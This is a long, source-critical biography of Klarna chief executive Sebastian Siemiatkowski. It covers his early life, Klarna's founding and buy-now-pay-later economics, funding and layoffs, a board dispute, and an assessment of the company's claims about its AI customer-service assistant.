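# Sebastian Siemiatkowski: a professional biography of Klarna's chief executive

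## From Uppsala and the Stockholm School of Economics to the founding of Klarna, to 2009

Sebastian Siemiatkowski is a Swedish entrepreneur who co-founded the payments company Klarna in 2005 and is its chief executive. Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million users in its results for the second quarter of 2026. People outside finance are more likely to know Siemiatkowski for his remarks about AI, which a Fortune headline in February 2025 summarized as a warning that AI could already do "any human job".

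The fullest account of the early years is Gold's *An outsider’s path to financial inclusion*, a profile on the website of Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm and major Klarna shareholder. Andrew Reed, one of Sequoia's managing members, sits on the board of Klarna's parent company, according to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*. For the years before Klarna, Gold quotes only Siemiatkowski, and later retellings don't add a second witness. Fore (2025), in *Klarna’s cofounder worked at Burger King and lived on welfare*, for example, takes most of the story and the best quotations from Gold. The account below therefore relies largely on Siemiatkowski's memory of his own youth, as reported in a friendly publication. Nothing in it is implausible, but few people have checked it in print.

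Siemiatkowski's parents left communist Poland for Sweden in 1980. They had to leave a daughter behind while they dealt with the immigration rules, and the Swedish press took up the case. She joined them a year later, when Sebastian, born in 1981, was a few months old. The family settled in Uppsala, a city north of Stockholm, and spoke Polish at home. His father, Michal, who had started out as a veterinarian in Poland, drove a taxi in Sweden. Money was so short that the family sometimes ate pancakes at every meal for a week. In the summers, when other children travelled, Siemiatkowski cycled to the library with his father and read science fiction and books about Ingvar Kamprad of IKEA and Richard Branson of Virgin.

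At 15 he went to work at Burger King, where he stayed for two years. Niklas Adalberth, later one of Klarna's founders, worked there too, and the two discussed ideas while making Whoppers, Siemiatkowski told EU-Startups in a 2019 interview. He told Gold that he now admires the chain for its "incredibly meticulous processes", which a business on thin margins needs. He went on to work as a carer for old people with dementia, a school teacher, and a telemarketer of internet subscriptions. He took to the last of these, and kept reworking his sales script until, one day, he closed 16 calls in a row. The Org's *Sebastian Siemiatkowski*, a short profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, also lists a period as head of sales at Djuice Uppsala, which Gold doesn't mention.

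Siemiatkowski's father wanted him to be a doctor, but he chose to study business at the Stockholm School of Economics, one of Sweden's leading universities. He was unhappy there. Many classmates were aiming for consulting or investment banking, and after the dot-com crash hardly anyone wanted to start a company (7%, by his guess, compared with 70% of Swedish students now). After two years he took leave together with Adalberth, by then a fellow student.

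The two qualified as bartenders, failed to find work on a cruise ship in Florida, and waited tables at a ski resort in St. Moritz. They used their wages to set off around the world without flying. In Sydney they missed the monthly cargo ship to Los Angeles and moved furniture for a month until the next one. Because of that delay, they had narrowly missed the date for re-enrolling by the time they had hitchhiked across North America and found a ship back to Europe. Siemiatkowski now had a year with no studies, job or money.

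Few dates are available for this period. Clay's *Who is the CEO of Klarna?*, a thin profile from a software vendor, says he was at the school from 2000 to 2007. If that is right, he returned to class in the autumn of 2004, after two years of study, one of travel and one lost year, and a few months before the company began. Some details have also changed in retelling. Gold says the pair documented their travels on YouTube, but the site did not open until 2005, so they can only have uploaded the films after the trip.

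Siemiatkowski lived on welfare until he found a job selling for a factoring company. Factoring means paying a business early for its unpaid invoices, in return for a fee. For example, a workshop that has billed a customer 1,000 kronor, due in a month, might take 970 today and let the factoring company wait for the money. Through this job Siemiatkowski met owners of small shops that were moving online and struggling with payments. The shops insisted on debit cards at the checkout to be sure of their money, but shoppers did not much like paying a stranger for goods they had not seen. Siemiatkowski wondered whether a third party could pay the shop straight away and collect from the shopper once the parcel had arrived. Swedish mail-order customers had long paid on receipt, but doing this for web shops was new. It was similar to factoring, since the third party would in effect be buying an invoice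 at the moment of sale.

NEXT Conference's speaker biography, *Sebastian Siemiatkowski*, instead dates the idea to his studies and has Klarna taking shape on the trip around the world. But Siemiatkowski told both Gold and EU-Startups that the idea came after the trip, during his sales job. His account is more credible, partly because it explains how a student knew what worried small web shops.

### How buy now, pay later works

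The trade now calls this kind of short-term checkout credit buy now, pay later (BNPL). Suppose a shopper orders a $100 coat online and picks Klarna's Pay Later option. Klarna's software decides within seconds whether to grant the credit. If it approves, Klarna pays the shop, less a fee, and the shop sends the coat. The shopper repays Klarna some weeks later, in one sum or in instalments, usually without interest. In a business description from mid-2025, Klarna reported that 98% of its transactions were interest-free, that its average loan lasted about 40 days and that the average balance per active customer was $80. The company also offers immediate payment, which involves no credit, and longer loans called Fair Financing, which last about 180 days on average.

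If a shopper never pays, Klarna takes the loss and the shop keeps its money. This protection is a large part of what the shop pays for. According to the annual report, credit losses in 2025 were 7.9 billion kronor, or 0.63% of gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total value of purchases paid for through Klarna in a period, up from 0.49% a year earlier. Klarna attributes the rise to its growth in the United States and to its longer loans, for which it must set aside more money at the start.

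Short loans also help the lender because money repaid after 40 days can be lent about nine times a year, so a modest stock of loans can fund a lot of shopping. At the end of 2025 borrowers owed Klarna 102 billion kronor, while purchases over the year came to 1,255 billion. Some of those purchases involved no credit, so the comparison slightly overstates how much shopping the loans funded. Because 84% of the loans run for three months or less, Klarna can tighten its lending and see the effect within a few months, while a mortgage bank would wait years.

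Klarna takes a share of the price from shops and says that, in return, more visitors complete their purchase, buy more at a time and come back. These fees are its largest source of revenue. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, analysed Klarna's F-1, the registration document that a foreign company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Based on the newsletter's percentages, about 57% of Klarna's revenue in 2024 came from merchant fees, 24% from interest, 12% from charges to consumers (mostly reminder fees for late payment) and 6% from advertising. In his letter to investors in the F-1, Siemiatkowski attacks traditional banks for living off late fees, but the newsletter pointed out that consumer charges had grown from 12% to 16% of Klarna's revenue outside interest between 2022 and 2024.

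Klarna earns little on each purchase. For 2025 it reported revenue of $3.5 billion on GMV of $127.9 billion, an average of about $2.74 per $100 purchase. Based on the breakdown in Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)*, about $1.64 of that came from shops and advertisers, 73 cents from interest, 31 cents from reminder fees and other consumer charges, and 6 cents from selling loans to investors. Individual purchases can differ considerably from this average. When a shopper pays an interest-free invoice on time, Klarna earns nothing directly from the shopper, and nearly all its revenue from the purchase is the shop's fee.

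Credit losses take about 63 cents of the $2.74. Interest on the money Klarna borrows, payment processing, marketing and staff take most of the rest. The company's adjusted operating profit for the year was $65 million, or 5 cents per $100, but Klarna made a loss after including the costs that figure leaves out. With margins this thin, a cut in staff costs quickly affects the result.

### Kreditor

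When Siemiatkowski returned to the school, he took the idea to Adalberth and a classmate, Victor Jacobsson, both of whom later left the company. They named the business Kreditor. Siemiatkowski told EU-Startups that none of the three had any experience in finance and that this helped, because they did not think like bankers. His account slightly understates the factoring job, but the three were outsiders to the industry.

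They entered Kreditor in an entrepreneurship competition at the school, before an audience that included the king of Sweden. The panel included a member of the Wallenberg family, long a power in Swedish business, and Stefan Persson, chairman of the clothing chain H&M. Kreditor came last of three start-ups. Siemiatkowski recalls that the panel thought the idea would never work and asked why the banks couldn't just do it themselves.

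People who knew online payments far better had reached the same verdict. In *Reflections on Klarna*, Johan Brenner (2025) recalls investing in DIBS, an early Scandinavian payment company that bought a firm called One Credit. One Credit had a product that let people pay for online purchases with a printed invoice. DIBS could not see why anyone would want paper when they could type in a card number, and closed it down. Kreditor then launched what Brenner calls essentially the same thing, in which customers bought online, received a paper invoice and paid within 30 days.

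Brenner lists what DIBS had missed: shoppers were wary of entering card details on a website, the first extra security checks for cards were clumsy, people liked to have the goods in their hands before they paid, and shops sold more when they could offer this. Brenner's firm, Creandum, invested in Klarna in 2016, so the account is not hostile and may flatter the company. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Klarna's description of itself as having pioneered a new approach to online payments, because the invoice was old and somebody had already put it on the web. The founders believed in it after better-informed people had given up, and then went out and sold it.

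Through a small network of angel investors at the school (private individuals who put their own money into very young companies), the founders met Jane Walerud, who paid about $60,000 for 10% of the business, valuing it at about $600,000. She invested before the company was incorporated, according to Code Sync's *Jane Walerud*. Walerud had worked in sales for Erlang Systems and had helped persuade the telecoms group Ericsson to release its programming language Erlang for anyone to use. According to Erlang Factory's *Jane Walerud*, she also talked the founders into building their system in Erlang.

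The founders spent the cash on engineers to build the first version. Besides pay, the engineers received nearly two-fifths of the shares left after Walerud's 10%, which gave them about a third of the company and more than three times the investor's stake. The founders assumed the engineers would stay and help build the business, but they left after a year and kept their shares. Siemiatkowski now calls the arrangement a mistake and says it taught him that contracts should leave no room for uncertainty. Start-ups usually guard against such losses with vesting, under which employees earn their shares over several years and forfeit any unearned ones if they leave early.

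According to Brenner, Kreditor handled its first transaction on April 10, 2005, for a Swedish bookshop called Pocketklubben. The founders drove around Sweden in an old Volvo and signed up small shops one at a time. Because they were asking shops to trust three students with their takings, they wore starched suits, printed their business cards on heavy paper and chose a telephone number ending in zeros, which at the time suggested a switchboard with many extensions. Siemiatkowski later told EU-Startups that these details had mattered less than the founders thought, and that the idea and their enthusiasm had persuaded people.

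Sources disagree about when Siemiatkowski became chief executive. The Org lists him as a board member from 2005 but as chief executive only from 2010. Klarna's annual report, which the board approved in February 2026, gives February 2005 for both roles. The annual report is much the better source, because a supervised bank has to be careful about how it describes its directors. The phrase "our two other founders" in The Org's text suggests that the text came from an older company biography, so the 2010 date may reflect a real event, perhaps a change of formal title. But The Org names no earlier chief executive, and 2005 should stand.

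Sources also differ on his degree. The annual report lists an M.Sc. in Economics and Business from the Stockholm School of Economics, without a year. The Org lists the same degree and dates it to 2007. Clay lists a bachelor's degree, which the annual report contradicts, but also gives 2007 as the end of his studies. Siemiatkowski therefore most likely completed a master's degree in 2007, about two years after he started running the company. The Stockholm School of Economics counts Klarna as a company that began there, and in 2015 it brought him back to chair the advisory board of its start-up incubator.

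Gold reports that revenue rose from 1.5 million kronor to 270 million in the early years, without saying which years, and that Kreditor turned a profit soon after it began. Such early profits were unusual for a start-up growing that fast. Siemiatkowski says they kept staff focused on customers, who were paying the salaries, rather than on the company's valuation. Gold writes that the company stayed profitable for 16 years, but the safer figure is the 14 given in Klarna's own business description, with losses starting after a 2019 decision to expand abroad, above all in the United States.

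By 2009 Kreditor had expanded into other Nordic countries, and its managers wanted a name that sounded less like a bank. Siemiatkowski told Gold that trust was no longer a problem and the company needed a name that would catch the eye. He remembers a consultant supplying 1,000 candidates. "Movondo" was the favourite until the staff rejected it and settled on "Klarna", from the Swedish for becoming clear. Gold dates the decision to 2009, while Brenner says the company changed its name in 2010. The difference may only mean that some months passed before the new name appeared on invoices.

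## Building Klarna into Europe's most valuable start-up, and the fall of 2022

Sequoia Capital acquired a quarter of Klarna in 2010 (Renbarger, *The Story of a Cap Table*, 2025). Michael Moritz, who led the investment, had sat on the boards of PayPal and Google. He and Siemiatkowski became close on long cycling rides through the Swedish countryside, according to Bloomberg's *How Klarna’s IPO Prep Got Tangled Up in a Boardroom Drama* (2024). Klarna was profitable and growing, and Siemiatkowski thought it could handle far more of online payments than invoices alone.

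### The attempt to process every payment

In a card payment, the issuer is the bank that gave the shopper the card, and the acquirer collects the money for the shop. Online shops usually also need a payment service provider to connect their checkout page to the various cards and local payment methods. Klarna supplied only one of those methods. Siemiatkowski wanted it to run the whole page through a new product, Klarna Checkout, and process every payment made there, including those by Visa and Mastercard.

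In Acquired's podcast interview *Building a Disruptive Payments Company (with Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski)* (2024), Siemiatkowski gives an unflattering account of his own dealings with a competitor. When he presented the plan to his board, he named two rivals to watch: Stripe, founded by two Irish brothers, and Adyen, a Dutch company. Klarna was then bigger than Adyen, so he went to see Adyen's chief and told him to sell, because "I'm going to run you over". Adyen's chief refused, and Siemiatkowski needed a few years to repair the relationship.

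Klarna then built its own system. Checkout did well in the Nordic countries, and Siemiatkowski says it handled more than half of Swedish online transactions for a time. Business Insider's *The deputy CEO of Swedish payments company Klarna is leaving the company* put Klarna's share at 30% in 2015, still a large share. Progress abroad was slow. Klarna spent much of 2010 to 2015 rebuilding its software to handle different countries' rules, above all Germany's. When Adyen announced some 50 new payment methods in Asia in 2013, Siemiatkowski forwarded the news to his engineers and complained that Klarna had not added one in two years. In 2015 Spotify, also based in Stockholm, chose Adyen over Klarna, a decision he calls "the final blow".

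The owners of Bambora, another Swedish payments company, had sold it as an "almost Adyen". Siemiatkowski could have done the same with Klarna, but he decided to compete for shoppers instead. Klarna kept its Checkout business until June 2024, when it agreed to sell it for about $520 million. Adyen and Stripe are now Klarna's biggest distributors, offering it to shops as one payment method among many.

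Gold's profile for Sequoia Capital describes how Siemiatkowski tried to fix the company after losing Spotify. He had already given engineers a fifth of their time for personal projects, as Google did, and put Lego and a ping-pong table in the recreation room, but neither had any effect. David Fock, now the chief product officer, blamed the division of labour. Sales staff took little interest in what they sold, engineers solved technical problems without much concern for the business, and product managers worked between them with no power over either. When something failed, each department could blame another. Klarna therefore reorganised into small teams on Amazon's model. Each team combined technical and business staff, had one problem to solve and worked from a mission statement about a page long.

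Siemiatkowski says that products came out faster afterwards, but he led the reorganisation himself and gives no figures. The success of a small team in Britain is better evidence for giving teams independence. Siemiatkowski had told the team not to offer BNPL for cheap goods such as clothes, because he thought people with credit cards didn't need it, and not to start with a large retailer. The team ignored both instructions and signed the fashion retailer ASOS, and the service was a great success.

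### A banking licence and the American market

Sweden's financial regulator granted Klarna a full banking licence on 19 June 2017, according to BIIA's *Klarna is the First Major European Fintech to Receive a Full Banking License*. Klarna had applied 20 months earlier. The licence let Klarna offer bank cards and salary accounts, though Siemiatkowski ruled out mortgages, as The Irish Times' *Swedish fintech leader Klarna wins banking licence* reported. He wanted Klarna to be the Ryanair of banking, a low-cost company that would undercut older banks. He also expected the licence to help abroad, where regulators had been unsure what to make of a company they saw as "kind of a bank".

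Klarna had opened offices in New York and Columbus, Ohio, in 2015, but its first American launch, built around Checkout, had little success. Siemiatkowski had assumed that Americans were content with credit cards, but debit cards were spreading much faster, especially among younger shoppers, and people who used them had much the same reasons to want BNPL as Swedes did. The Australian company Afterpay saw this first. It beat Klarna in a tender held by the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, and by the summer of 2019 it was well ahead.

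Klarna had an American instalment product running within two or three months, but retailers preferred to sign with the market leader. Siemiatkowski says the company asked itself how it could "create a perception of winning without actually winning". At first it padded its sales slides with European brands, until Afterpay's sales staff taught retailers to ask how many of those brands used Klarna in the United States.

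A browser inside Klarna's app worked better. Shoppers could use it to visit Amazon, for example, which did not offer Klarna in the United States. The app would create a single-use Visa card number and enter it at the checkout. Amazon received an ordinary card payment, and the shopper repaid Klarna in four instalments. Klarna could now lend to a shop's customers without the shop's agreement. It could also show retailers a chart on which its app had more downloads than Afterpay's. Sephora signed up, and Macy's did so later. Klarna had chosen to show downloads because it was ahead on them, though they are a poor measure of use. But shoppers did use the browser, and by 2024 they were spending more than $10 billion through it.

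Expansion ended Klarna's run of profits. In 2019 it made an operating loss of 1.1 billion kronor, after a profit of 160 million the year before, according to BusinessLIVE's *Sweden’s Klarna dips to first ever annual loss after US expansion* (2020). Unpaid loans contributed to the loss, as did investment in new markets, which is the usual explanation. City AM's *Fintech unicorn Klarna posts first ever annual loss* reported that credit losses had more than doubled to 1.86 billion kronor. That increase of at least 930 million was equivalent to nearly three-quarters of the swing from profit to loss. Klarna blamed its entry into new markets, where more customers were new to Klarna and less likely to repay on time.

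### From $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion

Early in the pandemic, an investor called Siemiatkowski and insisted that he start shrinking the company. He refused, and was soon glad he had, because lockdowns sent shoppers online. Investors had valued Klarna at $5.5 billion in August 2019, according to FinTech Futures' *Europe’s joint largest fintech start-up Klarna reports its first annual loss*. A year later, Klarna (2020) described itself as the most highly valued private fintech company in Europe. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led the last and highest-valued round of the boom, which came only three months after the previous one, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Klarna’s Second 2021 Raise Sees Valuation Top $45B* (2021). On 11 July 2022, Klarna (2022) announced that it had raised money at a valuation 85% lower.

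| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Approximate share of the company sold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | $460 million | $5.5 billion | 8% | FinTech Futures |
| September 2020 | $650 million | $10.65 billion | 6% | Klarna |
| March 2021 | $1 billion | $31 billion | 3% | Crowdfund Insider |
| June 2021 | $639 million | $45.6 billion | 1.4% | Crowdfund Insider |
| July 2022 | $800 million | $6.7 billion | 12% | Klarna |

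Klarna's changing valuation helps to explain why it spent so freely and then stopped. Siemiatkowski told Acquired that the company at one point burned about $1 billion a year. At a valuation of about $50 billion, it could raise that by selling 2% of itself annually, which he considered a small stake to give up for a chance at the American market. At $6.7 billion, raising the same sum would have meant selling about 15%.

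Klarna said its fall was in line with that of its listed competitors, which had dropped by 80–90% from their peaks. Moritz, by then Klarna's chairman, attributed the change "entirely" to investors' mood. The fall in fintech shares probably explains most of it, but not all, because Klarna's operating loss also grew by 59% in 2022, to 10.5 billion kronor, according to The Irish Times' *Payments firm Klarna posts smaller fourth quarter loss, eyes return to profit* (2023). Sequoia itself had stayed out of both rounds in 2021 and bought again only after the fall. The spending did bring some return, as the United States became Klarna's largest market by revenue in December 2022.

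### The layoffs of 2022

On 23 May 2022, seven weeks before that last round closed, Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna would lay off about 10% of its staff, or around 700 of some 7,000 people, according to BBC's *Klarna to cut 10% of staff as it warns of recession*. He blamed inflation, weaker consumer sentiment and the war in Ukraine, and warned of a likely recession. The layoffs had nothing to do with AI and came six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The fall in headcount that Klarna would later link to AI therefore started from a workforce it had already cut for financial reasons.

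*Inside the Layoffs at Klarna* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2022) draws on interviews with more than 30 current and former employees. On the morning of the announcement, an invitation to a compulsory meeting appeared in everyone's calendar, vanished within minutes and returned two hours later. At 4 p.m. Swedish time, staff watched a pre-recorded video in which Siemiatkowski said the layoffs would not affect the vast majority of them, but gave no number. Most learned that the cut was 10% from a TechCrunch article published during the meeting.

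American employees who were losing their jobs joined a call that lasted two or three minutes and allowed no questions. They lost access to Klarna's systems the same day. European employees waited overnight and knew they were safe only if they received no meeting invitation in the morning. Their direct managers had learned the details hours before, because executives feared a leak to the press.

In Sweden, Klarna offered people severance instead of formally dismissing them. They could take three months' severance, or five if they had been there for more than three years, and had ten days to decide. Executives argued that the standard Swedish procedure, which goes by length of service, would have cost Klarna less but left everyone uncertain for about six months. That is a fair argument for speed, but it doesn't explain the night of waiting. Finansförbundet, the largest union in Swedish finance,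 objected that Klarna had not consulted it, as Daly (2022) reported in *‘Tone deaf’ or a big help?*. Klarna had no collective agreement, so it had no duty to negotiate with a union.

On the Wednesday, executives took eight vetted questions from more than 1,000 that staff had sent in. Siemiatkowski told employees that they were superstars, and that superstars don't want unions negotiating for them. He called the outside criticism "unfair and uneducated" and said he would have expected critics to give the company 48 hours to have the conversation internally. About half of the staff interviewed came away with more confidence in the leadership than they had earlier that week, but almost all were disappointed by Siemiatkowski himself, who sounded bitter.

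Executives also said they saw this round as the last. Klarna announced another in September, according to Retail Banker International. It was probably small, since Gold puts the whole year's reduction at a little over 10%.

A second dispute began on 30 May, when Siemiatkowski shared a spreadsheet of laid-off employees on LinkedIn so that recruiters could find them. Sifted reported that it listed more than 550 names. CBS News' *Klarna faces backlash after CEO shares names of laid-off workers* reports that some readers called the post "tone deaf" and others objected to the publication of email addresses, which the employee who compiled the list then deleted. Siemiatkowski replied that the people on the list had added themselves and that he was only helping them to be seen.

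He is more open to criticism for the hiring that came before. On 4 May, less than three weeks before the video, Klarna had announced a new development centre in Lisbon and plans to hire another 500 people. Siemiatkowski has since said that he doesn't regret spending on marketing and new markets, but that Klarna hired too fast.

### Does buy now, pay later encourage debt?

The main public criticism of Klarna in these years was that buy now, pay later tempts people to buy things they can't afford. In a CNBC interview, Siemiatkowski answered that the average Klarna user owed $50, compared with $5,000 for the average credit card user, according to Glenbrook's summary, *Klarna CEO Defends Business Despite Massive Losses and Layoffs*.

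The comparison is weaker than it looks because Klarna's average covers 150 million customers, many of whom may have owed little or nothing at the time. The average is also a poor guide to people who struggle to repay or owe several lenders at once. Still, small loans repaid over a few weeks limit how much a person can owe Klarna, and interest-free debt doesn't grow the way an unpaid card balance does.

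Klarna's lending used to be more complicated. Siemiatkowski told Acquired that about two years after its founding, Klarna studied how Swedish banks made money from credit and copied them. A customer might sign up for 12 months without interest and then receive monthly bills showing two amounts. Paying the higher amount kept the plan interest-free, but paying the lower one moved the customer to a 36-month account at 20% interest. Some people did this by mistake. "You make a lot of money from doing those things," he said. Klarna took some years to ask whether customers had understood what they were agreeing to, and to start removing such terms.

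Siemiatkowski also argues that banks encourage some of the criticism because BNPL threatens their income from cards. He is confident, though he gave no data, that people who use BNPL will turn out to have less debt and pay less in fees than people who use credit cards.

### The co-founders

Jacobsson stepped down as chief financial officer in 2012 but stayed on the board. Adalberth stepped down as deputy chief executive in September 2015 and also initially stayed on the board. He said he did not want to die with a lot of money in his account, and gave $125 million to found Norrsken, a foundation that supports entrepreneurs with social aims, according to the World Economic Forum's *Niklas Adalberth*. Siemiatkowski still speaks warmly of him as a patient friend who "was always able to show me when I was wrong".

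By 2024 Siemiatkowski and Jacobsson were fighting over how Klarna should go public and how much power Siemiatkowski would have afterwards. Both held special rights to buy Klarna shares when other investors sold. Klarna wanted to abolish these rights so that it could set up a British parent company, a step towards listing. Siemiatkowski and Sequoia agreed, but Jacobsson lobbied shareholders against the move because he thought it would make it easier for Siemiatkowski to gain more control.

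The quarrel became public early that year. Matthew Miller, whom Sequoia had just placed on Klarna's board, tried to remove Moritz as chairman. Siemiatkowski flew to San Francisco to see the head of Sequoia, the firm reversed its position within days, and Miller lost his seat instead.

In the autumn, seven of the board's eight directors backed the removal of Mikael Walther, who had long represented Jacobsson's interests there (Finextra, citing the Financial Times). Both sides then wrote to shareholders. *Klarna director says he was ousted over CEO bonus objection* (Bergen and Gani, 2024) describes the letters.

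Walther wrote that the board was punishing him for challenging its plans. He had opposed extra voting power for Siemiatkowski and a bonus that he said would cost Klarna $2 billion directly and could be worth as much as $35 billion to Siemiatkowski in the long term. Moritz replied that the vote followed an investigation by the law firm Freshfields, and that the board had lost confidence in Walther because he had threatened to veto or stall important decisions, including one about the British parent company. According to Walther, Freshfields also alleged that he might have breached his duty of loyalty during the 2022 fundraising. He denied this and said he and Jacobsson had helped raise $500 million of that round.

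Klarna was then considering a listing at about $20 billion, so a bonus of $35 billion would presumably have required an enormous rise in the share price. But even the $2 billion was a large sum for a company that investors had valued at $6.7 billion two years earlier, and it was reasonable for a director to question it.

On 24 October 2024, 87% of voting shareholders approved Walther's removal, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna Shareholders Vote to Oust Director Amid Board Tension* (2024). The margin is weak evidence of who was right, because Siemiatkowski and Sequoia, both large shareholders, had already sided against Jacobsson over the parent company. Walther said the boardroom had lost an "independent voice", an odd description of a man who represented one of the two feuding founders. But he was right about where control was heading, because Siemiatkowski used Klarna's listing in September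 2025 to consolidate his hold on the company, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna CEO’s $1 Billion Stock Pledge Pays Off on Wealth Rise* (2025).

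## The claim that AI can do the work of Klarna's employees, 2023 to early 2025

Siemiatkowski first tried ChatGPT in November 2022, after people on Twitter recommended it. After Christmas he set out to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before everyone else wanted a meeting too. It helped that Sequoia owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, he recalls flying to San Francisco on the pretence of other business and learning that his two-hour meeting with Altman had been cut to 30 minutes. He used the time to offer Klarna as a test customer. He wanted it to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", a phrase that Hogg (2024), in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, repeats from an earlier Fortune interview.

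OpenAI accepted the offer, and the two companies opened a shared Slack channel. Klarna became the first European company with a ChatGPT plugin, according to *Klarna*, a customer story on OpenAI's website. The plugin let people ask ChatGPT for products such as sneakers under $150 and follow links to Klarna's price comparison tool.

The customer service chatbot grew out of work on disputes between shoppers and shops. When a shopper says a parcel never came and the shop insists it sent one, Klarna has to collect evidence from both and decide who bears the cost. Klarna had encouraged its staff to experiment with AI, and one team chose these disputes. Within two months the team had built a tool that helped staff decide cases. The tool used a method now known as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and passes them to the language model along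 with the question. Two months later the team had cleared what had been a permanent backlog and was asking for more cases.

The team then tried letting the AI answer customers directly. Klarna's rule was that customers should always know whether they were talking to a person, but a bug hid this in a few thousand conversations. When staff read the transcripts, they thought the AI had done well, which gave Klarna the confidence to go further. Siemiatkowski also gives a lot of credit to better manuals. He compares the AI to an employee who turns up each morning having forgotten everything about Klarna, so the instructions must be complete enough for a stranger to follow. Human agents got the improved manuals too, and by his account their service improved.

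### The hiring freeze

Klarna stopped most hiring before the chatbot went live. Siemiatkowski told the Telegraph that it was recruiting only engineers and that "there will be a shrinking of the company", according to The Next Web's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI ‘productivity gains’* (December 2023). He said that with tools like ChatGPT, Klarna needed fewer people for the same work. His reasoning was still fairly tentative. Vice's *Buy now pay later giant to shrink human workforce* quotes him as saying "let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out".

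Klarna planned to shrink without layoffs, by not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski estimated that people stay at a technology company for about five years, so about 20% leave each year, according to ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*. He promised those who stayed a share of the savings. Tech.co's *Klarna Boss Says He Can Operate on Half of His Staff* quotes the message to employees as "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual".

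Siemiatkowski dated the hiring freeze to September 2023 in remarks that Verdict reported, and to October in an interview with CBS News. Klarna never stopped hiring altogether. TechCrunch's *Klarna's CEO says it stopped hiring thanks to AI* (2024) counted more than 50 open positions that December and noted that Klarna had filled jobs in policy and partnerships as well as engineering.

### The launch figures

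On 27 February 2024 Klarna announced its AI assistant, which had been live for a month. It had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said that it did the work of 700 full-time agents and scored as well as they did on customer satisfaction. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. The assistant worked in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit in 2024.

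Klarna measured or estimated all of these figures itself. OpenAI repeats them on its website, but it supplied the technology, so it is not an independent source. Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People* pointed out that Siemiatkowski had not explained how Klarna arrived at the figure of 700.

The comparison with human agents is also inexact. About 30% of customers did not use the chatbot, and Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the most common reason was that they had met bad chatbots elsewhere and typed "Agent" at once. Human agents therefore dealt with the most wary customers, as well as the complex cases that the AI could not resolve. Siemiatkowski also explained that human agents often handle several chats at once and keep each customer waiting. The 11 minutes (he said 14 in the podcast) therefore mostly measure the customer's time rather than the labour a chat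 took.

Still, 700 is a plausible estimate. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, enough to occupy some 2,600 full-time agents handling one chat at a time. Klarna's figure makes sense if agents typically handled nearly four chats at once, or if the AI got the quicker ones. The second explanation probably matters, because Klarna normally used about 3,000 agents. By Klarna's estimate, then, the assistant had taken two-thirds of the chats but less than a quarter of the agents' work.

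Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, tried the chatbot and first called it "underwhelming" on X, according to IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago*. His longer account in The Pragmatic Engineer, *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), is more favourable. He bought something through Klarna and asked the bot about it. The bot always answered within 20 seconds, mostly by repeating or summarising Klarna's help pages and adding details of the order. It passed anything more complex to a human agent. It wrote Hungarian, Orosz's native language, as well as a person, and he could not get it to make anything up in 15 minutes of trying.

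Orosz concluded that the bot could replace most first-level support, where agents answer routine questions, and that this was hardly revolutionary. An engineer who had worked at Citibank told him that the bank had automated 95% of its telephone requests over two years from about 2008 and closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico. Orosz could not check satisfaction scores or the number of repeat inquiries by trying the bot himself. His trial does make it believable that the bot handled a large share of chats, since customers of a payments company keep asking the same few questions. It also suggests that Klarna could have automated many of the answers years earlier.

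The $40 million is harder to judge. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski defined it as the difference between Klarna's budget for outside customer service that year and what it now expected to spend. That is about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. Orosz calculated $19,000 each by assuming that 700 agents on duty around the clock meant 2,100 jobs. But Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's need had fallen from 3,000 agents to "a little more than 2,000", which rules out a cut of 2,100.

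### Who the 700 were

The 700 in Klarna's announcement is the company's estimate of how many full-time human agents would be needed to do the assistant's work. Klarna also laid off roughly 700 people in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Siemiatkowski put that reduction at around 800 and said that none of those people were customer service agents. The common story that Klarna fired 700 people and gave their work to AI is therefore wrong. Mora gives a version of it in *Klarna Claimed Its AI Was Doing the Work of 700 Employees*, writing that Klarna brought in AI to take over the functions of the 700 employees it had laid off.

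Siemiatkowski said that all of the roughly 3,000 customer service agents worked for outside contractors, not for Klarna. He wrote on X that these firms had 200,000 employees, while a Klarna spokesperson told Gizmodo that there were four or five firms with more than 650,000. Both said that the contractors would move agents to other clients. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that nobody had lost a job because of the AI assistant "as far as I know". He was right to qualify the claim, because Klarna was in a poor position to know. A contractor that loses the work of 700 agents might well hire fewer people or let some go.

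Siemiatkowski himself added to the confusion in his August 2024 letter to shareholders, which described the assistant as doing "the work of 700 employees", according to Finextra's *Klarna to use AI to halve workforce*.

He said he had published the number because politicians were too slow to think about AI and jobs. He didn't want to halt the technology, partly because less democratic countries would carry on with it. But he thought it was too easy to promise that new jobs would turn up. He gave the example of the European Union's translators in Brussels, saying nobody could tell a 55-year-old translator, "Don't worry, you're going to become a YouTube influencer." He wanted governments to support the people affected and to introduce electronic identification so that people could tell whether they were dealing with a human.

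### "All of the jobs"

Siemiatkowski had earlier spoken about contractors, but in August 2024 he told the Financial Times that Klarna was internally discussing reducing its own staff from about 3,800 to about 2,000, with no deadline (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*). If 20% of employees left each year and Klarna replaced none of them, reaching 2,000 would take just under three years.

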